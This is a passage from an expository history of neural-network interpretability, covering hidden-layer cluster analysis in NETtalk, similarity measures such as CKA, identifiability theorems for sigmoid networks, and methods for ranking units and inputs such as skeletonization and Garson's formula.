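Below that split, the tree was nearly the reverse of the earlier one. The vowels now grouped by where and how high the tongue is when a speaker makes them, and the consonants grouped by their typical letter. For example, the sounds that "t" stands for in "test", "thin" and "this" were close together.

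This reversal could have come from the new output code or from either of two other changes. Rosenberg averaged over sounds alone instead of letter-and-sound pairs, and measured distance by correlation instead of straight-line distance. The designers' alignment of letters with sounds probably affected the tree too. The sounds "f" and "p" formed a group, which makes sense because the designers always aligned the "f" sound of "ph" with the letter "p". If they had aligned it with the "h", that link would not exist.

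Rosenberg looked at ten vowels more closely with factor analysis, a method related to PCA that replaces many correlated variables with a few underlying factors, then rotates the factors to make them easier to name. Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance, and he named them lowness, backness and frontness. He used them to predict the textbook values for tongue height and position, with a correlation of 0.96 for each. Even three meaningless factors, fitted to only ten vowels, would give a correlation of around 0.6, so the 0.96 is somewhat inflated but still well above chance.

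The network had been given no information about tongues, so Rosenberg went back to the dictionary and counted how often each letter spells each of the ten vowels. The vowels of "boot" and "book", both made high and at the back of the mouth, are each spelled with "o" or "u" about half the time. A factor analysis of these counts alone, without any network, predicted the position of the tongue with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation for height was 0.79, which was not statistically significant.

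Much of the map that Rosenberg found in the hidden layer was thus a property of English spelling that, as far as he knew, nobody had described. The network may have added something for height, which he suggested depends on several letters together. Without the spelling table, a reader would have credited the network with the whole map.

### Words in the wrong cluster

Averages can also hide how a network treats individual words. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria tested the standard methods on a network modelled on NETtalk, with a 13-letter window and 300 hidden units. The network correctly pronounced all 2,998 of its training words, including many irregular ones, and 98.8% of 166 invented words.

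Clustering the averages gave a sensible tree, with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate groups. Bullinaria then clustered 72 individual words containing the letter "i". This tree appeared to divide them into long and short "i" sounds, but it put "give" with the long ones, next to "gibe", and "pint" with the short ones, next to "tint". The network pronounced both words correctly, so anyone who used the tree to predict its pronunciations would have been wrong about them.

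The reason is that an output unit's weights make it respond strongly to some directions in the hidden space and hardly at all to others, and the network makes no use of the distance between two activation vectors. Suppose an output unit receives 10h₁ − 10h₂ from two hidden units. The points (0.50, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.50) are only 0.07 apart, yet the first pushes the output up and the second pushes it down. The point (0.95, 0.10) is eight times as far from the first, but it also pushes the output up. "Give" and "gibe" share most of their letters and therefore most of their hidden activity, and the small difference that remains determines which vowel sound the network produces.

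PCA had a similar problem. The first three components explained only 24% of the variance, and the exceptions were still in the wrong places. Cutting the hidden layer to 30 units, about the minimum for the task, raised this to 38% but did not solve the problem.

Bullinaria next searched for the direction in the hidden space that best separates long from short "i". With 160 words the separation was perfect, but it was also perfect when he assigned the words to the two groups at random. In 300 dimensions, some direction will nearly always split 160 points into any two chosen groups. Even with 14,766 words and invented words, a more persistent search could separate random groups. Finding a direction that separates two classes is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that direction. The direction the search found for the real classes was 63 degrees away from the one the network used. In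 the 30-unit network the gap was only 3 degrees and the search could no longer separate random groups, which shows that the larger network's spare hidden units had made the analysis less reliable.

The simplest method worked best. Each phoneme had its own output unit, so Bullinaria plotted the words along the directions given by the output weights. "Give" and "pint" fell on the correct side, but close to the boundary. The plot also shows how damage causes errors. When he scaled down all the weights, the words drifted across the plot, and those near a boundary crossed it first. These were mostly rare exception words, which the network then pronounced as if they were regular, much as people with surface dyslexia do. The method depends on having one output unit per phoneme, and Bullinaria notes that it is much less simple with a more complicated output code, such as the articulatory one in the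 original NETtalk.

### Sonar echoes and three hidden units

Networks trained on a smaller task could be read more directly. In *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) trained networks to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock. The notes to their data set, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, describe 208 echoes, each represented by 60 numbers that measure the energy in successive frequency bands. The networks had two outputs, one for each kind of object, and between 0 and 24 hidden units.

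| Hidden units | Correct on new echoes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 85.7% |
| 3 | 87.6% |
| 6 | 89.3% |
| 12 | 90.4% |
| 24 | 89.2% |

These figures are averages over ten runs, and the training and test echoes both included every viewing angle. Three hidden units do almost as well as twelve, and a network with three has only 191 weights and biases. Gorman and Sejnowski analysed a network of this size and could relate its hidden units to physical properties of the echo, such as the width of the echo's frequency band and how the echo began and died away.

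The sonar network was easier to interpret because of its small number of units and its inputs. The 60 frequency bands have a natural order, unlike the letters of the alphabet, so one can plot the weights into a hidden unit as a curve and compare it with the spectrum of an echo. The sonar task also has only two possible answers, whereas NETtalk has to choose among some fifty phonemes and pronounce the "a" differently in "have" and "gave".

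### Is a network that reads a theory of reading?

These questions mattered especially to psychologists because they were using such networks as models of the mind. The best-known model of reading, a 1989 network by Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland, learned to pronounce single-syllable words and reproduced many findings about how quickly people read them aloud.

Michael McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that such a network is not a theory of reading. A theory should specify what a reader knows and how the reader uses it. The modellers could describe their network's design and training, but not what regularities it had learned, how its weights encoded them, or which features of the design made it succeed. General statements, such as that knowledge is distributed over many connections, are also true of countless networks that behave differently. McCloskey thought that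 networks could still be useful, as animal models are in biology. Researchers can experiment on networks more freely than on people, and what they learn may help them form a theory.

Seidenberg (1993) replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* that the theory lies in general principles about how knowledge is represented and learned, not in the individual network. These principles have support from outside the study of reading. If the facts about reading follow from them, the principles explain those facts, whereas a set of rules written to fit the same facts only describes them. On this view, researchers run a simulation to find out what the principles imply.

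The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can explain why a network produces a given result. Bullinaria's plots are a modest example of such an explanation. They show why his network reads exception words slowly and loses them easily when damaged, without relying on any one weight. They also leave the model open to refutation. Some patients can no longer read invented words but can still read familiar ones, and none of the forms of damage he tried produced that pattern. An explanation that can fail in this way is closer to what McCloskey wanted than a good fit between a network and a table of reading times.

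### From comparing trees to comparing distances

Sejnowski and Rosenberg had compared their three networks by looking at cluster trees. In *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell instead used a number to measure how similar networks were. Their question came from a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a mental state is its position in a space of neural activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two brains with different neurons have different spaces, so no position in one could match a position in the other.

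Laakso and Cottrell compared the distances between activation vectors instead of the vectors' positions. Their method gives two networks the same inputs, measures the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. For NETtalk's 79 vectors, each list would have 3,081 entries. The two invented networks above have identical lists, so their correlation is 1, although no unit in one behaves like a unit in the other. The method also works when the networks have different numbers of hidden units. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, using several input codes and hidden layers of various sizes, and found that the distances often agreed closely between networks.

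Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, applies a related idea to deep networks. Simon Kornblith, Mohammad Norouzi and colleagues, among them Hinton, introduced it for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). In its simplest form, one first subtracts each unit's average activation. For every pair of inputs i and j, one then multiplies the two activation vectors unit by unit and adds up the products. Call the result Kᵢⱼ in one network and Lᵢⱼ in the other. Then

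CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The value is 1 if the two sets of activations have the same shape up to rotation, reflection and overall size, and it is near 0 if they have little in common. As a check, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network from different random starts and asked which layer of one copy was most similar to a given layer of another. CKA picked the corresponding layer more than 99% of the time, while older measures based on canonical correlation usually failed.

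MohammadReza Davari, Stefan Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving a subset of the activation vectors can change the CKA score drastically even when the classes remain just as easy to separate. Conversely, a high score can hide a small difference that the output depends on, like the one between "give" and "gibe" in Bullinaria's trees.

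Max Klabunde and colleagues (2025) compared many such measures in *ReSi*, a benchmark of cases where there is independent reason to call two networks similar or different. Some of the networks had learned from partly random labels, and others had learned to rely on a misleading shortcut in the data. No measure did best in every case, so researchers claiming that two networks represent their inputs in the same way have to say what kind of similarity they mean and choose a measure that fits it.

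## Linear networks and weight symmetries, 1988 to 1994: what mathematics settled about the hidden layer

Measures such as CKA compare the hidden layers of trained networks. For some designs, mathematicians worked out in advance how much two hidden layers can differ when their networks compute exactly the same function. Infinitely many hidden layers give the same outputs if the hidden units are linear. The number is usually finite for sigmoid units, although it is enormous for a network the size of NETtalk.

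### Copying the input through a narrow layer

A linear unit passes on its weighted sum without applying a sigmoid. Several layers of linear units can compute only what a single layer of weights could, so many researchers considered them uninteresting. Simulations suggested that backpropagation seldom got stuck in bad solutions, but nobody had a mathematical result to support this. Baldi and Hornik (1989) studied linear networks in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* because the linear case was simple enough to analyse completely.

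Their main example is an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its *n* inputs at *n* outputs after passing them through a smaller number *p* of hidden units. Let B be the table of weights into the hidden layer and A the table of weights out of it, and suppose that each input has an average of zero. Then

hidden activations: h = Bx

outputs: x̂ = Ah = ABx

error: E = the average of ‖x − ABx‖² over the training examples

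The answer depends on the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input varies and how much each pair varies together. PCA finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions of greatest variation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition* (Bourlard and Kamp, 1988) showed that the best autoencoder with *p* hidden units keeps only the part of the input that lies along the *p* directions of greatest variance.

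Baldi and Hornik went further and described the whole error surface. They assumed that the covariance matrix is invertible and that its eigenvalues are all different, λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λₙ. They then looked for the critical points, the settings of the weights at which the error has no slope in any direction. Choose any *p* of the eigenvectors, and let U be the matrix with these as its columns. The critical points that make full use of the hidden layer are

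A = UC and B = C⁻¹Uᵀ, for any invertible p × p matrix C

E = (the sum of all n eigenvalues) − (the sum of the p chosen ones)

The error is lowest when the chosen eigenvectors are the first *p*. Every other choice gives a saddle, a point where the error rises in some directions and falls in others. Critical points that use fewer than *p* dimensions are saddles too. The error therefore has no other local minima, and the best product AB is unique.

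A network with two inputs and one hidden unit shows what this means. Suppose that each input has a variance of 5 and that their covariance is 4, so the covariance matrix is [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. The inputs tend to rise and fall together. The eigenvalue is 9 along the diagonal where they are equal and 1 along the diagonal where they are opposite. The critical points are these, apart from changes in the scale and sign of the hidden unit:

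| Hidden unit h | Two outputs | Error | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | h, h | 1 | minimum |
| (x₁ − x₂)/2 | h, −h | 9 | saddle |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 10 | saddle |

The best network gives the average of its two inputs as both outputs, so it loses only the difference between them. The network in the second row keeps only the difference, and its error is 9. Halving its outputs raises the error to 9.25, but tilting its direction by an angle θ towards the other diagonal changes the error to 9 − 8 sin²θ, which is lower for any small tilt. At 10 degrees, the error is 8.76.

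Saddles can still slow training, and there are many of them. With 16 inputs and 5 hidden units, all but one of the 4,368 ways to choose the eigenvectors give saddles. In a related conference paper, Baldi pointed out that saddles with lower error are harder to escape because fewer directions lead downwards from them. He and Hornik nevertheless thought that training was unlikely to stop at a saddle, especially if the weights change after every few examples, which makes the path less regular.

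Bourlard and Kamp also showed that putting sigmoids in the hidden layer does not help an autoencoder whose outputs are linear. Whatever the hidden units compute, the output layer combines the *p* hidden values using fixed weights, so all the outputs lie in a flat space of *p* dimensions, and PCA already finds the best such space. A sigmoid is almost straight near zero, so a network with small weights into the hidden layer can come as close as desired to the PCA solution. They tested this on 60 speech vectors of 16 numbers, with 5 hidden units. Backpropagation could not improve on the PCA solution when it started there, and it always ended with a higher error from random starting weights.

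The result does not extend to networks with sigmoid outputs. The eight-input network of 1986 reproduced eight patterns through three hidden units. A linear network of the same size would lose four-sevenths of the variance, because the eight patterns vary equally in seven directions and the network can keep only three of them.

### A known subspace with unknown units

Baldi and Hornik's theorem can be used to predict what a linear autoencoder will do without looking at its weights. In the worked example, the trained network turns the new input (3, 1) into (2, 2), with a squared error of 2. In general, the squared error on a new input is the squared distance from that input to the subspace that PCA finds. Retraining from different random weights leads to the same function.

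None of this determines what any single hidden unit does, because C can be any invertible matrix. If one linear network has hidden activations h₁ and h₂, another can have h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, with output weights that exactly undo the change. Only the scale and sign are free when there is a single hidden unit, but when there are more, each unit can be almost any mixture of the principal components.

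Removing a unit can therefore give different results in networks that compute the same function. Suppose the network in the example gets a second hidden unit, so it can copy both inputs perfectly. In one version, one unit carries the sum of the inputs and the other carries the difference. Removing the sum unit raises the error to 9, while removing the difference unit raises it to 1. In another version, each unit carries one input, and removing either raises the error to 5. An observer would conclude that the first network has an important unit and a minor one, while the second has two equally important units.

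Baldi and Hornik expected C to look "random" in trained networks. They thought this was the main reason earlier researchers had not noticed the connection with PCA in their simulations, and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units. Weight decay, which Hinton had used to make his diagrams readable, removes only part of the freedom in choosing C. It discourages stretching the hidden activations, but rotating them leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. The two versions above are rotations of each other if the sum and difference are scaled suitably.

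A distributed code can thus arise even when the task is simple and its solution is fully known. The way to understand this network is to describe the subspace rather than try to name the units.

### Classifiers and discriminant analysis

In 1990 Andrew Webb and David Lowe found a comparable description for the hidden layer of a nonlinear classifier. Their theorem allows any kind of hidden unit and any number of hidden layers, but it requires linear output units with biases, a squared error, and output weights that minimize that error for the current hidden activations. In the simplest version, there is one output per class, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

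Under these assumptions, the total squared error is a constant minus a quantity J that measures how well the last hidden layer separates the classes. For a layer with a single hidden unit,

J = Σₖ nₖ²(mₖ − m)² / Σ(h − m)²

Here nₖ is the number of examples in class k, mₖ is the unit's average activation for that class, and m is its average over all examples. The sum in the denominator runs over the examples. With several hidden units, covariance matrices replace the two sums. If the output weights are kept at their best values, any training step that reduces the error increases J. Increasing J is a form of discriminant analysis, a statistical method for finding measurements on which the classes are far apart compared with the overall spread.

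Suppose the unit's activations are 0.9 and 0.7 for two examples of one class, and 0.3 and 0.1 for two of the other. The class averages are 0.8 and 0.2, J is 0.72/0.40 = 1.8, and the constant is 2, so the error is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If training moves the activations to 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the class averages stay the same but J rises to 2 and the error falls to zero.

The theorem also reveals a bias toward large classes. The network weights each class by the square of its size, whereas ordinary discriminant analysis weights each class by its size. At the same distance from the overall average, a class with ten times as many examples has a hundred times the influence on the hidden layer. If a network separates common classes more clearly than rare ones, the cause may therefore be the training set and the error function. *On the Discriminatory Power of Adaptive Feedforward Layered Networks* (Osman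 and Fahmy, 1994) later expanded the theory linking these networks to discriminant analysis.

NETtalk and the sonar networks had sigmoid outputs, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. It also describes the hidden layer as a whole and doesn't determine what each unit does. Any invertible mixing of the hidden activations leaves J unchanged, although sigmoid units can't produce every such mixture.

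### How many sets of weights compute the same function

Sigmoids remove most of the freedom that linear units have. Héctor Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units:

y = c + v₁ tanh(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + vₘ tanh(wₘ · x + bₘ)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. In a network with tanh hidden units, two kinds of change to the weights clearly leave the output the same. One is swapping two hidden units together with all their connections. The other is reversing the sign of a hidden unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the bias and incoming weights reverses the sign of the unit's output, and reversing the outgoing weights cancels that change.

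Sussmann proved that if two minimal networks give the same output for every input, they differ only in the order of their hidden units and in some flipped signs. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. It is not minimal if a hidden unit has no effect on the output or has the same activation for every input, or if two units have identical or exactly opposite incoming weights and biases and could be merged.

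With *m* hidden units, there are m! orders and 2ᵐ combinations of signs. For 80 units, as in NETtalk, the number of versions is

80! × 2⁸⁰ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴²

NETtalk used the logistic function, which has a slightly different form of the same symmetry. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), flipping a unit also requires adding its old outgoing weight to the bias of the next unit. Flipping the "not both" unit in Bland's exclusive-or network turns it into a "both" unit, changing its outgoing weight from 1 to −1 and the output bias from −1.5 to −0.5. With two hidden units there are 2! × 2² = 8 versions of each solution, so Bland's sixteen combinations are two solutions in eight versions each.

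Those two solutions agree on the four inputs of exclusive-or but not elsewhere. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the version with "not both" and "at least one" outputs 1, while the simplest version with "only the first" and "only the second" outputs 0. Sussmann's theorem requires knowing the output for every real-valued input, which a training set never supplies. Researchers found no matching units in NETtalk's three networks, probably because the networks computed different functions that agreed on most of the training words.

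NETtalk's input code allows further changes to the weights that don't affect the output. Exactly one of the 29 units at each letter position is on, so adding any number to all 29 weights from one position into a hidden unit, and subtracting the same number from that unit's bias, leaves its activation unchanged for any text. The seven positions and 80 hidden units allow 560 independent adjustments of this kind, each of any size, so infinitely many weight settings produce the same pronunciation of every text.

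Other mathematicians extended the theorem to different kinds of networks. Helmke and Williamson (1992), in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, solved the uniqueness problem for networks with one input, one output and almost any activation function that a power series can describe. Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, showed that one can also identify the weights of continuous-time feedback networks. The general question is now called identifiability. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, state it as whether a network's input-output function uniquely specifies its architecture, weights and biases.

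### Reading the layers from the output

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that the output of a network with more than one hidden layer determines the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and all the weights, up to the same swaps and flips. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, outlines the proof.

The method treats the input as a complex number, t, instead of a real one. For real inputs, a tanh unit's output always lies between −1 and 1. For complex inputs it has poles, points near which the output grows without limit. A unit in the first hidden layer computes tanh((wt + θ)/2), and its poles are at

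t = ((2k + 1)πi − θ)/w, for every whole number k

These poles are evenly spaced along a line. The distance between neighbours is 2π/|w|, which gives the size of the weight, and the position of the line then gives the threshold θ, apart from its sign.

A unit in the second layer receives the first unit's output as part of its input. Near a pole of the first unit, this input grows without limit and passes through infinitely many of the second unit's poles. The second unit's poles therefore crowd together around each pole of the first. A third layer adds poles that crowd around those of the second, so the number of levels of crowding equals the number of layers. Once the first layer's weights are known, the spacing of the crowded poles determines the second layer's weights, and so on through the network.

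Fefferman had to exclude some special cases. No weight may be zero, and the thresholds within a layer must be nonzero and differ in absolute value. The ratio of the weights from one unit to two units in the next layer must also not be too simple a fraction. Otherwise, one unit's poles at the odd numbers and another's at the even numbers could together look like a single unit's poles at all the whole numbers. Randomly chosen weights satisfy all the conditions with probability 1.

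The proof does not give a practical way to recover a network, because it requires perfect knowledge of the output, and extending a measured function to complex inputs magnifies even tiny errors. It also applies only to tanh units. Many later networks use units that output their sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so infinitely many sets of weights again produce the same function.

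### Unique weights without a unique meaning

Someone who wants to understand a trained network usually has its weights already. Sussmann and Fefferman's theorems show that, apart from swaps and flips, no other weights in the same architecture would compute exactly the same function. An explanation of the weights therefore cannot depend on an arbitrary choice of C, as it can in a linear network. A sigmoid acts on each unit separately, so one cannot freely mix two units and undo the mixture in the next layer.

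But a definite set of weights may have no short description. NETtalk's weights and biases completely specify its behaviour, yet most of its hidden units have no single role. The theorems apply equally to the symmetry network, whose weights are easy to explain, and to a network with random weights that performs no task. They don't depend on what the inputs stand for, so they cannot show that a unit represents vowels or the width of a sonar echo.

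Uniqueness also depends on the two functions being exactly equal. Consider these two networks with one input:

0.5 tanh(1.01x) + 0.5 tanh(0.99x)

0.9 tanh(1.01x) + 0.1 tanh(0.99x)

The outputs of the two networks never differ by more than 0.004. In the first network, the two units appear equally important, while in the second, one unit appears to account for nearly all of the output. Both networks are minimal, and they are correctly classed as different under the theorem, but no realistic test of their performance would distinguish them. Training only has to reach a low error, so it can produce either network.

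### Deep linear networks and current theory

Baldi and Hornik stated that the main features of their error surface also hold for linear networks with several hidden layers. Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) that every local minimum of such a network's error is a global minimum, whatever the network's depth and width, and that all other critical points are saddles. He also found that depth can make saddles flatter. For example, if two weights in a chain must multiply to 1, the error is (1 − ab)², and raising both weights from 0 to 0.1 lowers it from 1 to 0.980. With three weights, the error is (1 − abc)², and raising all three from 0 to 0.1 lowers it only to 0.998.

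Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli, in work that began to appear in 2013, described how deep linear networks move across this surface during training. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights are small and suitably aligned. The task then splits into independent parts, each a pattern of inputs that goes with a pattern of outputs. If s is the strength of one such pattern in the data and u is how much of it a network with one hidden layer has learned, then

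du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

where τ sets the speed of learning. The growth is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again as u approaches s. Starting from u = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned after 1.3τ, and one of strength 1 after 3.5τ. The network therefore learns strong patterns first, in separate stages, even though its overall function is linear and its weights change smoothly.

In a 2019 paper, Saxe and his colleagues applied this to data about living things. The network learns broad distinctions, such as plants versus animals, before narrow ones, such as one bird versus another, because the broad ones account for more of the variation in the data. Children tend to learn in the same order. Like the PCA theorem, this analysis describes directions in the hidden layer rather than the role of each unit.

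Deep linear networks are now a standard solvable example in a larger research programme. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging from such examples, from the study of very wide or very deep networks, and from simple laws that relate a network's performance to its size and data. This theory deals mainly with training and with coarse statistics, such as the average error. They acknowledge that it is still little used in the everyday design of networks, and that nobody has yet found a simple description of real data.

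They argue that nothing in a neural network is hidden from the researcher, and that the obstacle to understanding it is "complexity" rather than "opacity". This is also true of the networks of the 1980s. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and hope that each will help the other. They do not intend the theory to describe every detail of a network, and expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. These may well include the symmetry network, whose two hidden units are too few for averages to be of much use.

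## Removing units and ranking inputs, 1988 to 2004: finding out which parts matter

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky wrote that anyone who looks inside a neural network sees only "a big pile of goo". They considered cluster trees like NETtalk's a step towards understanding a network, but they also wanted to know what each unit contributes. To find out, they removed a unit and measured how much worse the network performed. Scientists who used networks as statistical models similarly wanted to know what each input contributes, and often tried to work it out from the weights alone.

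### The error without a unit

Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons not to judge a unit's importance by the size of its outgoing weights. The effects of large weights may cancel out in the next layer. The units that receive them may be saturated, meaning their input is already so large that more hardly changes their output. Those units may also have only small outgoing weights. The original unit may have almost the same activation for every input, in which case a bias could replace it.

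They therefore defined the relevance of unit i by the effect of removing it:

ρᵢ = (error without unit i) − (error with unit i)

The error is the total over the training set, so measuring relevance exactly takes a separate pass through the data for each unit. NETtalk's hidden layer would need 80 passes.

To avoid this cost, they derived an approximation. Imagine that a gate αᵢ multiplies the activation oᵢ of each unit before it reaches the next layer:

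oⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ)

The unit works normally when αᵢ = 1 and is absent when αᵢ = 0, so ρᵢ = E(0) − E(1), where E(α) is the error with the gate at α. The slope of the error at αᵢ = 1 is the value that this ratio approaches as γ approaches 1:

[E(γ) − E(1)] / (γ − 1)

Now assume that the ratio stays roughly the same all the way down to γ = 0. Then

∂E/∂αᵢ ≈ [E(0) − E(1)] / (0 − 1) = −ρᵢ

and therefore ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ. Backpropagation can compute this slope for every unit in a single pass, and the gates never actually have to move.

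The approximation assumes that the error changes linearly as a unit is removed, which can be far from true. Suppose the output is σ(10h − 5), the target is 1 and the hidden unit h has an activation of 1. Removing the unit lowers the output from 0.993 to 0.007, so its relevance is 0.99, but the slope gives an estimate of only 0.07. Mozer and Smolensky used the estimates only to rank units.

They also had to change the error measure used to estimate relevance. Networks usually learn by reducing the squared error, but its slope almost vanishes once the outputs are near their targets, so for relevance they used the plain difference between output and target. They tested this on a network whose output should be on when inputs A and B are both on (the rule), or when all four inputs are off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and the other learned the exception. Switching off the rule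 unit would give wrong answers for four of the 16 possible inputs, and switching off the exception unit for only one. Over 100 runs, the average relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error the values were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranks the exception unit higher. The network always learns the exception last, so that case has the largest remaining error and dominates the squared-error estimate.

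Another example shows how weights can mislead. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with four inputs and one hidden unit on ten examples, in which input A always matched the correct output. These are the averages over 100 runs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight into the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

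The network can be right every time using only input A. But its weights follow the correlations, so B appears to matter more than a third as much as A. The relevance estimates and the exact measurement both single out A. The exact measurement was 5.36 for A and close to zero for the other three inputs.

### Trimming a network to its skeleton

Skeletonization uses relevance to make a network smaller. One trains the network until its outputs are close enough to their targets, removes the least relevant unit, and repeats both steps a preset number of times. The final network should be small enough to describe with a few rules.

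In the main demonstration, the network had to tell "east" trains from "west" trains using seven features of their cars. Two features are enough, either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. Six of the seven features correlate with the answer, so the trained network used nearly all of them. When Mozer and Smolensky trimmed the inputs to two, one of these pairs was left in each of the 100 runs. Seven features make 21 pairs, so removing inputs at random would succeed in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%. The other trimming methods they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

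Trimming a larger network can also avoid the difficulty of training a very small one. In one task, two inputs selected which of four others the network should copy to its output. Networks that started with four hidden units failed in 17% of runs, while those trimmed from eight to four never failed. The trimmed networks typically needed 45 passes through the data in total, compared with 52 for those that started with four.

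However, a skeleton is a different network from the original. The original train network relied on nearly all seven features, while the skeleton relies on two. The skeleton shows that those two are enough, but not that the other pair would have worked equally well. Mozer and Smolensky also accepted a loss of accuracy. They wrote that, to understand a task, one may prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is always right. For instance, removing the exception unit from their rule-and-exception network leaves the rule "A and B", which is correct for 15 of the 16 inputs.

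### Garson's formula

By the 1990s, ecologists, hydrologists and medical researchers were using small networks instead of regression, the standard method for predicting one quantity from several others. Regression gives each input a coefficient, and users of networks wanted something comparable. *Entering the Black Box of Neural Networks*, a medical paper accepted in 2002, used relevance and sensitivity analysis to find which clinical variables mattered most in a network that predicted pneumonia.

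A popular alternative was a formula that G. D. Garson published in 1991, which needs only the weights. Kingston, Maier and Lambert (2003), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, set it out in steps. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from that hidden unit to the output. Then

rᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼvⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼvⱼ|

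importance of input i = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Σⱼ rₖⱼ

The quantity rᵢⱼ is input i's share of everything that passes through hidden unit j. The second line adds up each input's shares over all the hidden units and rescales the totals to sum to 100%.

In this version, vⱼ cancels out of the fraction, so the weights into the output have no effect on the ranking. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of plant waste, uses another version that multiplies each share by |vⱼ| before adding. The two versions can give different results. If input 1 has 75% of the weight into hidden unit A and 25% of the weight into B, and the output weights are 9 for A and 1 for B, then input 1 has an importance of 50% in the first version and 70% in the second.

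Both versions use absolute values. Kingston and colleagues identified this as a weakness because an input may push the output up through one hidden unit and down through another. The network below has two inputs and two hidden units, A and B. Input 1 has a weight of 3 into both A and B, while input 2 has a weight of 1 into A and −1 into B. The output weights are 1 for A and −1 for B.

| Input | Path through A | Path through B | Sum of paths | Garson's importance |
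|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × (−1) = −3 | 0 | 75% |
| x₂ | 1 × 1 = 1 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | 2 | 25% |

If the hidden units are linear, the output is (3x₁ + x₂) − (3x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so x₁ has no effect. Garson's formula still assigns x₁ three-quarters of the importance.

In 2002, Julian Olden and Donald Jackson proposed keeping the signs of the weights. Their connection weight method scores each input by summing the products of the weights along its paths to the output, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. For a linear network, this sum is exactly the input's coefficient, so the method gives the correct scores of 0 and 2 here.

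With sigmoid hidden units, the output is σ(3x₁ + x₂) − σ(3x₁ − x₂), and neither method describes it well. When x₁ is 0, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.46. When x₁ is 1, the same change raises it only to 0.10. Input 1 has no effect when x₂ is 0, but it changes how much input 2 affects the output. Statisticians call this an interaction, and giving each input a separate score cannot represent it.

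### Tests on data with known answers

De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, report that Olden and Jackson compared several methods for ranking inputs on ecological data and found that the results depended on the method. Nobody can tell from field data which method is right, because the true importance of each variable is unknown. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, therefore generated artificial data from known numerical relationships, trained networks on these data, and compared the ranking from each of eight methods with the true one.

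The average similarity to the true ranking was 0.92 for the connection weights method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. It was the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly; the others found only the first few important inputs or none. Garson's formula did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other method.

In *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, Fischer (2015) argued that most earlier comparisons had methodological shortcomings, and ran a new simulation in which Garson's formula did better than connection weights on every sample. A simulation can only show which method works for the relationships its designers chose. Summing the paths works well when an input pushes the output steadily in one direction, but it can fail completely when the effect changes direction.

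The illustrative symmetry network is an extreme case. Its two hidden units have opposite input weights and the same output weight, −6, so the products of the weights along each digit's two paths add up to zero. The connection weights method would therefore rate all six digits as irrelevant. Garson's formula would give each of the two middle digits 29% and each of the two outer ones 7%, even though all six are equally important to whether a string is symmetrical. The weights differ only so that each half-pattern produces a different sum. Removal gives a better answer, since holding any one digit at 0 causes exactly eight errors in the 64 strings.

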